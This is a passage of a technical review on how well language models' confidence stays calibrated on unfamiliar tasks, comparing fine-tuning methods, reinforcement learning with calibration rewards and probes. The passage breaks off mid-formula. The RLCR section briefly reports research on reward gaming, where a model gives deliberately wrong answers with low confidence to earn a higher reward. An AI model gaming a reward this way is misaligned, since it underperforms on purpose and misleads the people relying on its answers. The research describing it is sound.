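Three of the methods freeze the pretrained weights and train a small number of new ones. LoRA adds a correction to some of the network's weight matrices. If the original matrix $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the new one is

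$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. With $d = 768$ and $r = 8$, this means training about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000. Adapters are small extra layers inside the network, and prefix tuning adds trainable vectors that the network reads alongside the text.

Two other methods train all the weights but keep them close to their pretrained values. One adds a penalty that grows with the distance from those values. The other, Mixout, randomly resets some weights to their pretrained values at each training step.

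He, Chen and Zhu's own proposal, joint training, has the model continue its pretraining task while it learns the new one. In its fullest form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) + \beta\,\|h\|$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's predictions $p$ for hidden words in Wikipedia text are from the original model's predictions $p_0$. The third discourages large internal representations $h$, which can produce extreme confidence. A simpler form of joint training hides words in the task's own text and trains the model to recover them, without comparing its predictions with the original model's.

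The table gives accuracy on the familiar dataset in each pair and ECE on the shifted one, averaged over five runs.

| Fine-tuning method | SNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI ECE | Quora accuracy (%) | TwitterPPDB ECE | SWAG accuracy (%) | HellaSWAG ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 | 4.06 | 91.3 | 10.09 | 84.0 | 8.80 |
| Adapter | 91.3 | 1.98 | 90.2 | 9.84 | 82.4 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 89.9 | 1.70 | 88.5 | 8.55 | 80.0 | 4.38 |
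| Prefix tuning | 89.1 | 1.53 | 87.7 | 8.02 | 80.7 | 5.76 |
| Penalty on distance | 91.1 | 0.87 | 90.0 | 8.01 | 84.2 | 8.21 |
| Mixout | 90.7 | 1.14 | 89.8 | 5.75 | 83.2 | 7.52 |
| Joint training, task text | 92.0 | 1.26 | 90.4 | 6.49 | 84.5 | 7.64 |
| Joint training, Wikipedia | 91.7 | 1.20 | 90.5 | 1.27 | 83.5 | 5.23 |
| Joint training, Wikipedia, with label smoothing | 91.8 | 1.90 | 90.4 | 2.21 | 83.6 | 1.62 |

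LoRA cut ECE on MNLI from 4.06 points to 1.70, but its accuracy on SNLI fell by two points. If better calibration required losing accuracy, the methods that lost more accuracy should have gained more calibration, but on the inference datasets they did not. Prefix tuning lost 2.8 points of accuracy on SNLI and the penalty on distance lost 0.8, yet the penalty gave the lower calibration error on MNLI. Joint training on the task's own text lost no accuracy and was still better calibrated than LoRA.

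Every method also had a weak spot:

- LoRA lost four points of accuracy on SWAG, where its ECE rose from 1.38 to 5.12. It hardly helped on tweets.
- Adapters made calibration worse on both SWAG and HellaSWAG.
- Prefix tuning had the lowest accuracy on SNLI and Quora.
- The penalty on distance worked very well on MNLI and barely at all on HellaSWAG.
- Mixout cost 2.5 points of accuracy on the tweets themselves, and its results there varied a lot between runs.
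- Joint training with Wikipedia left an ECE of 5.23 on HellaSWAG unless He, Chen and Zhu added label smoothing. It also requires text from the original pretraining collection, which many developers don't release.

The result on tweets is the table's best evidence that joint training with Wikipedia lowers confidence selectively. It cut ECE on tweets from 10.09 to 1.27, while accuracy on Quora fell by less than one point. If the original calibration error was all overconfidence, the model's average confidence fell by 8 to 11 points on tweets and by only 2 to 4 on Quora pairs. Before joint training, the model was more confident on tweets (96%) than on the kind of text it was trained on (94%).

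He, Chen and Zhu got a similar result on the commonsense datasets when they added label smoothing. ECE was 1.20 on SWAG and 1.62 on HellaSWAG, a total of 2.8 points. Lowering the ordinary model's confidence by the same amount on both datasets could not have brought the total below 7.4. Label smoothing on its own had been a poor trade-off for Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa, but here calibration on familiar text also improved slightly, while accuracy on SWAG fell by 0.4 points.

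The tweet result also weakens the earlier explanation, which seemed plausible, that models are overconfident on TwitterPPDB because its labels follow a looser definition of a paraphrase. Neither Quora nor Wikipedia contains information about that definition. The different labels may still explain some of the lost accuracy, but models can evidently avoid overconfidence despite them.

These results come from one encoder with plenty of training data, and LoRA's confidence has been less reliable elsewhere. *C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA often produces overconfident predictions when a generative model has only a few training examples. *Bayesian low-rank adaptation for large language models* (2023) adds a correction for uncertainty about the LoRA weights and reports that it greatly improves LLaMA2-7B's calibration, including on unfamiliar data. This suggests that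 training fewer weights is not enough to keep confidence reliable.

### Label smoothing on generative models

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) applied label smoothing while tuning Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on three instruction datasets, then tested each tuned model on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Smoothing lowered ECE in every comparison and changed accuracy by about one point at most. With the Tulu 3 instructions, for example, Mistral's ECE on MMLU fell from 9.6 to 2.8, and its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 60.3%.

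This looks much better than Desai and Durrett's results, but both are consistent with the arithmetic above. Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa was almost perfectly calibrated on familiar text, so lowering its confidence could only do harm there. The instruction-tuned models were overconfident on all three benchmarks, and lowering confidence across the board helps as long as the reduction is smaller than the overconfidence. Huang and colleagues didn't measure calibration on the instruction data itself, so they may have missed some loss of calibration there.

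Smoothing helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama more than the 3-billion one, and helped the 1-billion one least. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the trouble small models with large vocabularies have concentrating probability on one token. Such models are less prone to overconfidence, so smoothing has little to correct.

Smoothing can also lower accuracy on the shifted text, a drop that ECE alone wouldn't show. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on the harder ARC-Challenge. Smoothing lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 76.2% and didn't improve ECE (18.7 with smoothing, 18.3 without).

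### Different targets for different examples

Xie and colleagues' own method, EUA-Cal, starts from an observation about timing. In their experiments, ECE reached its lowest point early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They therefore save a copy of the model from the best-calibrated stage and use it as a reference for the rest of training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) + \beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

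Here $p_{\text{early}}$ is the early model's prediction for a training example. The second reference, $q$, depends on how close the example is to each class's average representation in the early model. It is confident when the example is near the middle of one class and uncertain when the example is between two classes.

The effect is a kind of label smoothing that varies by example. Suppose there are two labels, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2, and $q$ happens to equal the early prediction. If the early model gave the correct label a probability of $e$, the loss is lowest when the final model gives it

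$$p = \frac{1 + 0.4e}{1.4}$$

The target is 89% for an example with an early probability of 60%, and 99.7% for one with an early probability of 99%. Desai and Durrett's smoothing would have used a target of 90% for both.

EUA-Cal barely reduced accuracy on familiar text. On ARC-Easy, accuracy was 92.7%, against 92.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, and ECE fell from 6.5 to 1.7. ECE was about half that of ordinary fine-tuning on two of the three shifted datasets, and less than half on the third. If the ordinary model's calibration error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 97% to 99% on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. On that assumption, EUA-Cal lowered average confidence by 5 to 8 points on ARC-Easy and by 11 or 12 on the other two, so the reduction was partly specific to shifted text.

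EUA-Cal did lower accuracy on ARC-Challenge, by 2.2 points. IB-EDL, a rival method that has the model estimate how much evidence it has for each answer, kept accuracy at 79.8% there, but its ECE was 11.1, compared with 9.3 for EUA-Cal. On CommonsenseQA, the model's confidence was still off by 12.5 points with EUA-Cal. EUA-Cal's reference predictions cover only the training examples, so any benefit on other text depends on how well the model generalises from them.

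### Rewarding uncertainty directly

CALM, the method that Jin and colleagues published in August 2026, uses entropy instead of an earlier copy of the model. It generalises temperature scaling by giving every token $y$ in the vocabulary its own temperature $\tau_y$ and offset $l_y$:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y/\tau_y + l_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/\tau_i + l_i}}$$

Training then works on two levels. The lower level adjusts the network's weights to predict the correct answers using these temperatures and offsets. The upper level adjusts the temperatures and offsets to maximize the uncertainty of predictions on held-out inputs, which don't need labels. A constraint links the two levels so that training can't raise uncertainty without regard for correct answers.

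Jin and colleagues tested CALM on four assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the assistants on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks. The table shows their results beside EUA-Cal's. CALM's starting figures come from the assistant before any further training, while EUA-Cal's come from a model with ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Easy.

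| Method and model | Shifted test | ECE | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, Llama 3.1 | Multiple choice | 17.8 → 10.5 | 66.8 → 64.5 |
| CALM, Vicuna | Multiple choice | 5.8 → 3.8 | 44.7 → 45.0 |
| CALM, OLMo 2 | Multiple choice | 11.2 → 8.8 | 59.7 → 59.0 |
| CALM, Mistral | Multiple choice | 33.5 → 8.2 | 59.8 → 51.6 |
| EUA-Cal, Llama 3 | ARC-Challenge | 18.3 → 9.3 | 79.8 → 77.6 |
| EUA-Cal, Llama 3 | SciQ | 6.7 → 2.5 | 92.4 → 92.2 |
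| EUA-Cal, Llama 3 | CommonsenseQA | 25.4 → 12.5 | 72.1 → 73.1 |

CALM's largest gain in calibration came with its largest loss of accuracy, 8.2 points on Mistral. This is partly because Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy above 80% of its starting value. A stricter limit might have reduced both the loss and the gain. Their results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably between runs. The same Llama model lost an average of 5.8 points across five general benchmarks, so the loss wasn't confined to the test questions.

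CALM did better on free-text answers. When Jin and colleagues trained on one set of trivia questions (PopQA) and tested on another (TriviaQA), average calibration error fell from 8.5 points to 6.7, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. In this test, they measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed in meaning. Label smoothing had errors of 30 to 100 points on the same test.

On familiar data, CALM was worse calibrated than temperature scaling. When training and test questions both came from the multiple-choice set, CALM's ECE was 17.5 for Llama and 25.3 for Mistral, compared with 2.2 and 5.6 for temperature scaling. CALM did raise accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points, which temperature scaling can't do. Oddly, both models were better calibrated on the test questions after CALM training on Alpaca than after CALM training on the multiple-choice set itself.

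A low ECE means little if accuracy has fallen sharply. When Jin and colleagues removed the link between CALM's two levels, Mistral's ECE was still only 9.2, but its accuracy was 25.8%, about what random guessing would give with four options. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) also trained a model on calibration error alone and got an ECE near zero with an accuracy of 25%.

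### Better on both, once

Xiao, Hou and colleagues also reported the most favourable results for assistants. They fine-tuned the same four assistants on the correct answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, which wasn't in the training data, all four became more accurate and better calibrated. Mistral's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.6%, and its ECE fell from 13.2 to 4.2.

But Jin and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, got very different results when they used this method as a baseline for CALM. With Alpaca as the training data, it lowered accuracy in three of the four assistants and worsened calibration in two. Even on familiar multiple-choice questions, ECE was about 24 for all four models, compared with 2 to 7 in the original paper. The two experiments used different amounts of data and different training settings. Because the method is so sensitive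 to these details, it can't establish that calibration can generally be improved without lowering accuracy, although the original results show that it sometimes can.

### When the exchange is unavoidable

Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that above a certain accuracy, a trade-off between accuracy and calibration is unavoidable. They define this threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, which is impossible for a model above it. This is true by definition and doesn't establish where the threshold lies for a real network, which they acknowledge is an unsolved problem.

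They illustrate this with a second version of their method, which also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. It raised Llama's accuracy on familiar questions from 62% to 83%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.0, compared with 2.4 for the first version. On ARC-Challenge, however, both versions were 80% accurate. The extra accuracy was evidently specific to the familiar question sets, so this is weak evidence of a general limit on how reliable an accurate model's confidence can be.

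Within one kind of text, accuracy and low ECE need not conflict. Giving every answer 70% confidence brought the film-review classifier's ECE to zero without changing any answers, though it made the confidence useless for finding mistakes. In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a more useful method for an image classifier. They scale each prediction's confidence according to how far the fine-tuned model's scores have moved from the original model's, without changing the predicted class. This improved calibration on both familiar and unseen classes.

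The trade-off between calibration on familiar text and calibration on shifted text is harder to avoid, because avoiding it requires telling the two kinds of text apart. Suppose the same sentences occur in both, and a model's answers to them are right 90% of the time by one source's labels and 60% by the other's. If the model gives them a single confidence, its calibration errors on the two sources must add up to at least 30 points. Only knowing which source a sentence came from would help. Where the text itself is recognisably different, the trade-off is not inevitable, and joint training shows that a model can largely avoid it. The trade-off therefore comes mostly from methods that lower confidence everywhere.

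Some recent methods are designed to treat unfamiliar inputs differently from familiar ones. *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* (Rudner, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian prior, which specifies before training which settings of the weights are plausible. This prior favours weights that give uncertain predictions on inputs meaningfully different from the training data. Fine-tuning balances this preference against fitting the labelled examples, so the model is pushed towards uncertainty mainly on unfamiliar inputs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* uses a prior that also adapts to the new inputs themselves, raising uncertainty for those far from the training data. This method is not specific to text.

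Rudner and colleagues tested their priors on image and text classification. The abstract lists improvements in calibration, in detecting inputs with unfamiliar meanings, and in selective prediction, where a model answers only when it is confident enough, but it doesn't list accuracy. Selective prediction depends on error ranking, which the main results for joint training, CALM and EUA-Cal don't measure. Better calibration could also worsen this ranking. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains the confidence that models state in words, found signs of such a trade-off on SimpleQA, a test so hard that every method got only about 5% of the answers right.

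## Whether generative models' own confidence carries over to new tasks

The methods in the previous section fine-tune a model on one kind of question and test it on another. An assistant in everyday use gets medical questions, algebra and trivia, and nobody fits a new temperature for each. Its users need a given level of confidence to correspond to the same accuracy on every task.

Someone who can't see a model's internal states can estimate its confidence from the probability of its answer, from agreement among repeated answers, or from a confidence score the model generates as text. The probability takes the least compute. For answers longer than one token, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't score lower just for being long. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 90% have a joint probability of 65% and a geometric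 mean of 87%. Neither figure necessarily matches the chance that the answer is right.

Answer probabilities are also less informative when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the reasoning has usually named the answer already. The final tokens then get a probability close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor results of answer probabilities in their experiments to this effect. The expected calibration error (ECE) on one test was 36 points.

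Measuring how often a model's answers agree takes many runs and a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing. It also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes only one run and works with any commercial model, but the number tends to be coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the confidences stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

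### An early test of transfer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of which had no post-training. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in many subjects, as long as the options were labelled with letters. Just replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration.

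For free-text answers, the model wrote an answer and was then asked whether it was true. The probability it gave to "true" served as its confidence. This worked reasonably well when the prompt included 20 worked examples, and poorly without them. The examples came from the same test as the question, so the good results show how well the method works when the model has a sample of the new task, not when it has none.

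Kadavath and colleagues tested transfer more directly using P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model gives before answering. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question in TriviaQA and fine-tuned the model to predict the share that were correct. They then tested it on other tasks, and repeated the test after training on every task in the table except GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the results for the largest model.

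| Test | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Trained on trivia only: Brier | Wider training: AUROC | Wider training: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.151 | 0.87 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.194 | 0.99 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.164 | 0.88 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.200 | 0.75 | 0.121 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.431 | 0.85 | 0.108 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model ranked questions even better than on trivia, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with a Brier score more than four times as high as after the wider training. On story completion, neither the ranking nor the accuracy of the probabilities carried over, because the model gave nearly everything a low probability. Its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% every time.

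Most of these errors were underconfidence, whereas language models are usually criticized for overconfidence. Wider training improved the ranking on GSM8K but turned underconfidence there into overconfidence. So whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on a new task can depend on which other tasks it was trained on.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested how far P(IK) depends on what a particular model knows, rather than on how hard the question is in general. They took two models with different pretraining data and selected the trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average P(IK) was only about 6 points higher on the questions it alone got right than on those only the other got right. Much of the score therefore seems to reflect how hard a question is for any model. That may be part of why P(IK) transfers poorly to new tasks, since an obscure name suggests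 that a trivia question is hard but doesn't help a model judge whether it can do a sum.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their post-trained models looked badly calibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that no temperature could fix. Jin and colleagues later found that a temperature fitted to one domain often fails on another.

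### How recent models stand

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state a probability for each answer. They wrote the questions themselves and kept them private, so no model could have trained on them. Fifty need spatial reasoning, fifty are calculations, fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and fifty ask for something practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

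Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, and the paper ranks Claude as the best calibrated, but the difference between their Brier scores is too small to appear in three decimals. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it can't rank models by calibration alone. The worst scores are better evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. Guessing at random with 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse, some of them with reasonable accuracy. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was one of the newest.

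The models showed little overconfidence on the unknowable questions. The better models reported about 25% confidence, which is correct for a blind guess, and were right somewhat more often than that. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on these questions, though it was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and words in books. Models seem to judge their confidence better on questions that are clearly unanswerable than on ones that look answerable.

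Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a plan they had registered in advance. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law-school entrance test, where they got 59% right, but underconfident on science trivia and reading passages, where they did very well. Only the smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, didn't follow this pattern.

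Those question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which a model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from American life tables. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

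### How difficulty can pass for unfamiliarity

Psychologists have long known this hard-easy effect in people. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it moves less than accuracy does when the questions get harder or easier. If accuracy on a set of questions is $p$, average confidence $c$ might follow

$$c = m + b\,(p - m), \qquad c - p = (1 - b)(m - p)$$

where $m$ is the accuracy at which the two agree and $b$ is the share of a change in accuracy that confidence follows. In LifeEval, the true probability rose by 82 points from the hardest questions to the easiest and confidence by 46, so $b$ is about 0.56. A line through the two averages gives $m$ as about 66%.

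A model that behaves this way would look perfectly calibrated on a test of familiar questions where it gets 66% right. On another test, where it gets 40% right, its confidence would fall only to 51%, which is 11 points too high. With 5% right, it would be 27 points too high. A researcher who compared these tests would report that calibration had failed under shift, although the calculation doesn't depend on the new questions being unfamiliar. On a test with 90% right, the same model would be 11 points underconfident.

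New tasks are often harder than the training task, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. To separate them, a study can compare familiar and unfamiliar questions of equal difficulty, or keep the test fixed and change the training. The answer format should also stay fixed, because adding a "none of the above" option worsened calibration in Kadavath's models. Jin and colleagues used free-text answers in both training and testing.

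Models can largely avoid the hard-easy effect, at least on LifeEval. The reasoning models had an ECE of 3.7 points and the chat models 15.0, although their guesses were about equally good. For each extra point of difficulty, overconfidence grew by 0.17 points in the reasoning models and by 0.73 in the chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it grew by almost exactly one point, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. But difficulty is unusually easy to see in LifeEval because each question states the width of the margin, while trivia questions include no such label.

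### Paying for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a model to state better numbers. Their method, RLCR, is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. It takes the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence,

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

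An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if the model reports 70% confidence, and 0.40 if it reports 100%. In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores at most $p^2$ on average, so the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty lacks that second property, because a model can get a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by trying to answer a hard question. Damani and colleagues showed this in a small guessing game, where a model trained with the logarithmic penalty was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy. The same penalty did not cause this problem on real questions.

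"Beyond Binary Rewards" trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack the facts to be sure of its answer. With reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 3 points, compared with 37 with the ordinary reward, and accuracy was one point lower. On six other datasets, average ECE was 21 points with RLCR and 46 with the ordinary reward. The paper also trained a second model on mathematics problems.

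| Test | Trained on HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | Trained on HotpotQA: ECE | Trained on mathematics: accuracy (%) | Trained on mathematics: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62 | 3 | 48 | 18 |
| TriviaQA | 61 | 6 | 61 | 10 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42 | 16 | 43 | 10 |
| MATH-500 | 45 | 19 | 60 | 12 |
| GSM8K | 86 | 20 | 90 | 12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91 | 30 | 90 | 34 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12 | 34 | 12 | 54 |

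The HotpotQA model's confidence was most reliable on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was almost the same as on HotpotQA, and least reliable on the hardest and easiest tests. Its accuracy ranged from 12% to 91% across all seven tests, but its average confidence stayed between about 46% and 67%, assuming it was overconfident throughout on the hard tests and underconfident throughout on the easy ones. It seems to have learned a level of confidence that suited HotpotQA and stayed fairly close to it elsewhere. Much of the apparent failure on new tasks is therefore the hard-easy effect.

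A poorly calibrated model can look well calibrated on an easy test, because high confidence is usually right there. The model trained with the ordinary reward gave 85% to 100% confidence on every answer, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on CommonsenseQA was only 9 points because it happened to get 91% of the questions right.

Results on SimpleQA are good evidence that unfamiliarity worsens calibration independently of difficulty. Both trained models answered 12% of the questions correctly, but ECE was 20 points higher after training on mathematics than after training on factual questions. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern, with RLCR training on mathematics carrying over well to competition mathematics but only to a limited degree to factual questions.

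*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports the reverse case, where only difficulty changes. When a newer Qwen model trained with RLCR on mathematics went from one mathematics test, MATH-500, to a harder one, MinervaMath, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

The paper traces this to the confidences the model states before RLCR begins, fewer than 5% of which are below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model tries, and the pressure to state a particular confidence more or less often is at most proportional to how often the model already states it. A confidence stated once in a hundred answers therefore gets very little pressure, even if it would earn a high reward. To fix this, the researchers first fine-tune the model on examples with confidences spread evenly over the whole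 range. Across 16 tests, this improved both calibration and ranking for RLCR and four similar methods.

RLCR's small loss of accuracy may also depend on the model. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) found that RLCR made a 3-billion-parameter Llama better calibrated but less accurate than the ordinary reward did. It suggests that the model may have been giving deliberately wrong answers with low confidence more often, although in theory this shouldn't earn a higher reward.

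### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* has the model state its confidence twice, once before it starts reasoning and once after it answers. The first estimate can depend only on the question, so its target is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed. The second is about one answer, so its target is 100% if that answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. If six of eight attempts at a problem are right, the first target is 75% for all eight, while the second is 100% for the six right attempts and 0% for the other two.

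The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives results for the confidence each model stated as a number after answering.

| Test | 7B: accuracy (%) | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: accuracy (%) | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (familiar) | 78 | 2.8 | 0.81 | 82 | 2.2 | 0.80 |
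| GPQA | 38 | 9.3 | 0.59 | 58 | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 63 | 8.2 | 0.81 | 57 | 11.1 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 5 | 29.6 | 0.67 | 5 | 39.9 | 0.67 |

The figures in the familiar row are slightly too favorable, because the researchers used those same questions to choose which stage of training to keep. The 30-billion-parameter model's result on GPQA is still the best transfer in these studies. Its accuracy was 24 points lower than on mathematics, but its ECE was about the same. The version of GPQA used has only 198 questions, however. The smaller model's ECE on GPQA was also tolerable, but its AUROC was 0.59, so its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

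TriviaQA is the clearer test of unfamiliar material because it asks for facts instead of calculations, and the models still got around 60% right. Their ECE rose by 5 to 9 points. SimpleQA is both unfamiliar and extremely hard. The line fitted to LifeEval predicts that a model with 5% accuracy would be overconfident by 27 points, close to the smaller model's 29.6 on SimpleQA. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different models, but it suggests that difficulty alone could account for a large part of the error.

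A model could be well calibrated on its training task and still be poorly calibrated on others. When the researchers swapped the two targets, the smaller model's ECE on mathematics improved slightly, to 2.4 points, but its ECE on SimpleQA rose from 29.6 to 52.9.

On TriviaQA, the ranking of answers by confidence stayed more reliable than the level of confidence, as it had on arithmetic for Kadavath's model. But *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that the ranking was no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5, on biomedical questions when difficulty rose sharply. Rescaling the confidence can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

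### Calibrating by agreement

All of this training needs right answers, which a new task often lacks. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents BASC, a method that uses agreement between repeated answers instead, with little computation. BASC takes two answers to each of a few hundred questions and records only whether they match. One match is weak evidence about a single question, so BASC combines matches across answers with similar token probabilities. If a hundred answers have a token probability near 90%, and a second attempt matches in 60 of them, then 60% is a reasonable confidence for the next answer with that score. BASC fits a step function that never falls as the score rises, and afterwards needs only one answer per question.

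Zollo and colleagues applied BASC to token probabilities and to a score that a small model learns from the language model's internal states. They tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. For mathematics and general questions, the table compares BASC fitted on the dataset it is tested on with BASC fitted on a different one. For languages, they always fitted BASC on one group of languages and tested it on another. All figures are ECE in points.

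| Source of confidence | Mathematics: same dataset | Mathematics: different dataset | General questions: same dataset | General questions: different dataset | Mathematics in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 13.5 |
| Stated number | 13.5 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 17.5 |
| BASC on token probability | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| BASC on internal states | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 | 7.6 |
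| Agreement among 100 answers | 3.7 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 4.5 |

Token probabilities, stated numbers and direct agreement are not fitted to any dataset, and their errors barely change between the paired columns, which confirms that the test questions are about equally hard in both. The rise in BASC's error on mathematics from 4.5 points to 14.0 must therefore come from fitting it on unfamiliar data. When fitted on such data, BASC on token probabilities does worse than the raw probabilities it was meant to correct.

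The language results are better, with 7.6 points for the version that uses internal states against 13.5 for token probabilities. But changing the language is also the mildest test. The subject is always mathematics, and the eight languages, which include English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic, all have many millions of speakers, so the models had probably seen plenty of each. Zollo and colleagues left out the test languages only when fitting the small score model and the step function.

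The hardest shift was among general questions, where BASC had to transfer between science questions, trivia and questions people typed into a search engine. Its error there was still roughly half that of token probabilities. Asking each question 100 times and measuring how often the answers agree requires no transfer, but it left an error of 14 points whether or not the dataset was familiar. Agreement measures how consistent a model is, and a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer to a factual question.

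## Whether confidence estimators trained on one task work on another

Even when a model is consistently wrong, a second model trained on labelled mistakes might catch the error. Those labels usually come from a few benchmarks that don't much resemble users' questions, so the second model helps on a new task only if what it learned about mistakes on the benchmarks still applies.

Kamath, Jia and Liang tested this in 2020, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They took a BERT model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tried to make it decline questions it would probably get wrong. To do this they trained a calibrator, a small separate classifier that uses the model's answer probabilities and simple features, such as passage length, to predict whether an answer is right. The calibrator learned from a mix of familiar questions and questions from one other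 dataset, and was tested on a mix of familiar questions and questions from a dataset it had never seen. With the calibrator, the system could answer 56% of the questions while keeping 80% accuracy on those it answered, compared with 48% when it used the model's own probability.

Training the estimator on a sample of one kind of unfamiliar text helped it with another kind, but all the datasets involved picking an answer out of a passage. Later studies test whether an estimator trained on trivia works on arithmetic, or whether one trained on summaries works on questions.

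### How a probe is built

Most of these later estimators are probes, which use a language model's internal states. Building one takes four steps:

1. Put some questions to the language model, and save its answers and the internal states it computed while writing them.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong, by comparing it with a reference answer or by asking another language model to judge.
3. Train a small model to predict the mark from the internal states.
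4. Give the small model the internal states for a new answer, and use its output as the confidence.

The simplest small model is linear. If $h$ is the list of numbers for an answer (3,584 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5), the probe has one weight for each number, collected in $\theta$, and a constant $b$. With $y_i = 1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, training looks for the $\theta$ and $b$ that minimise

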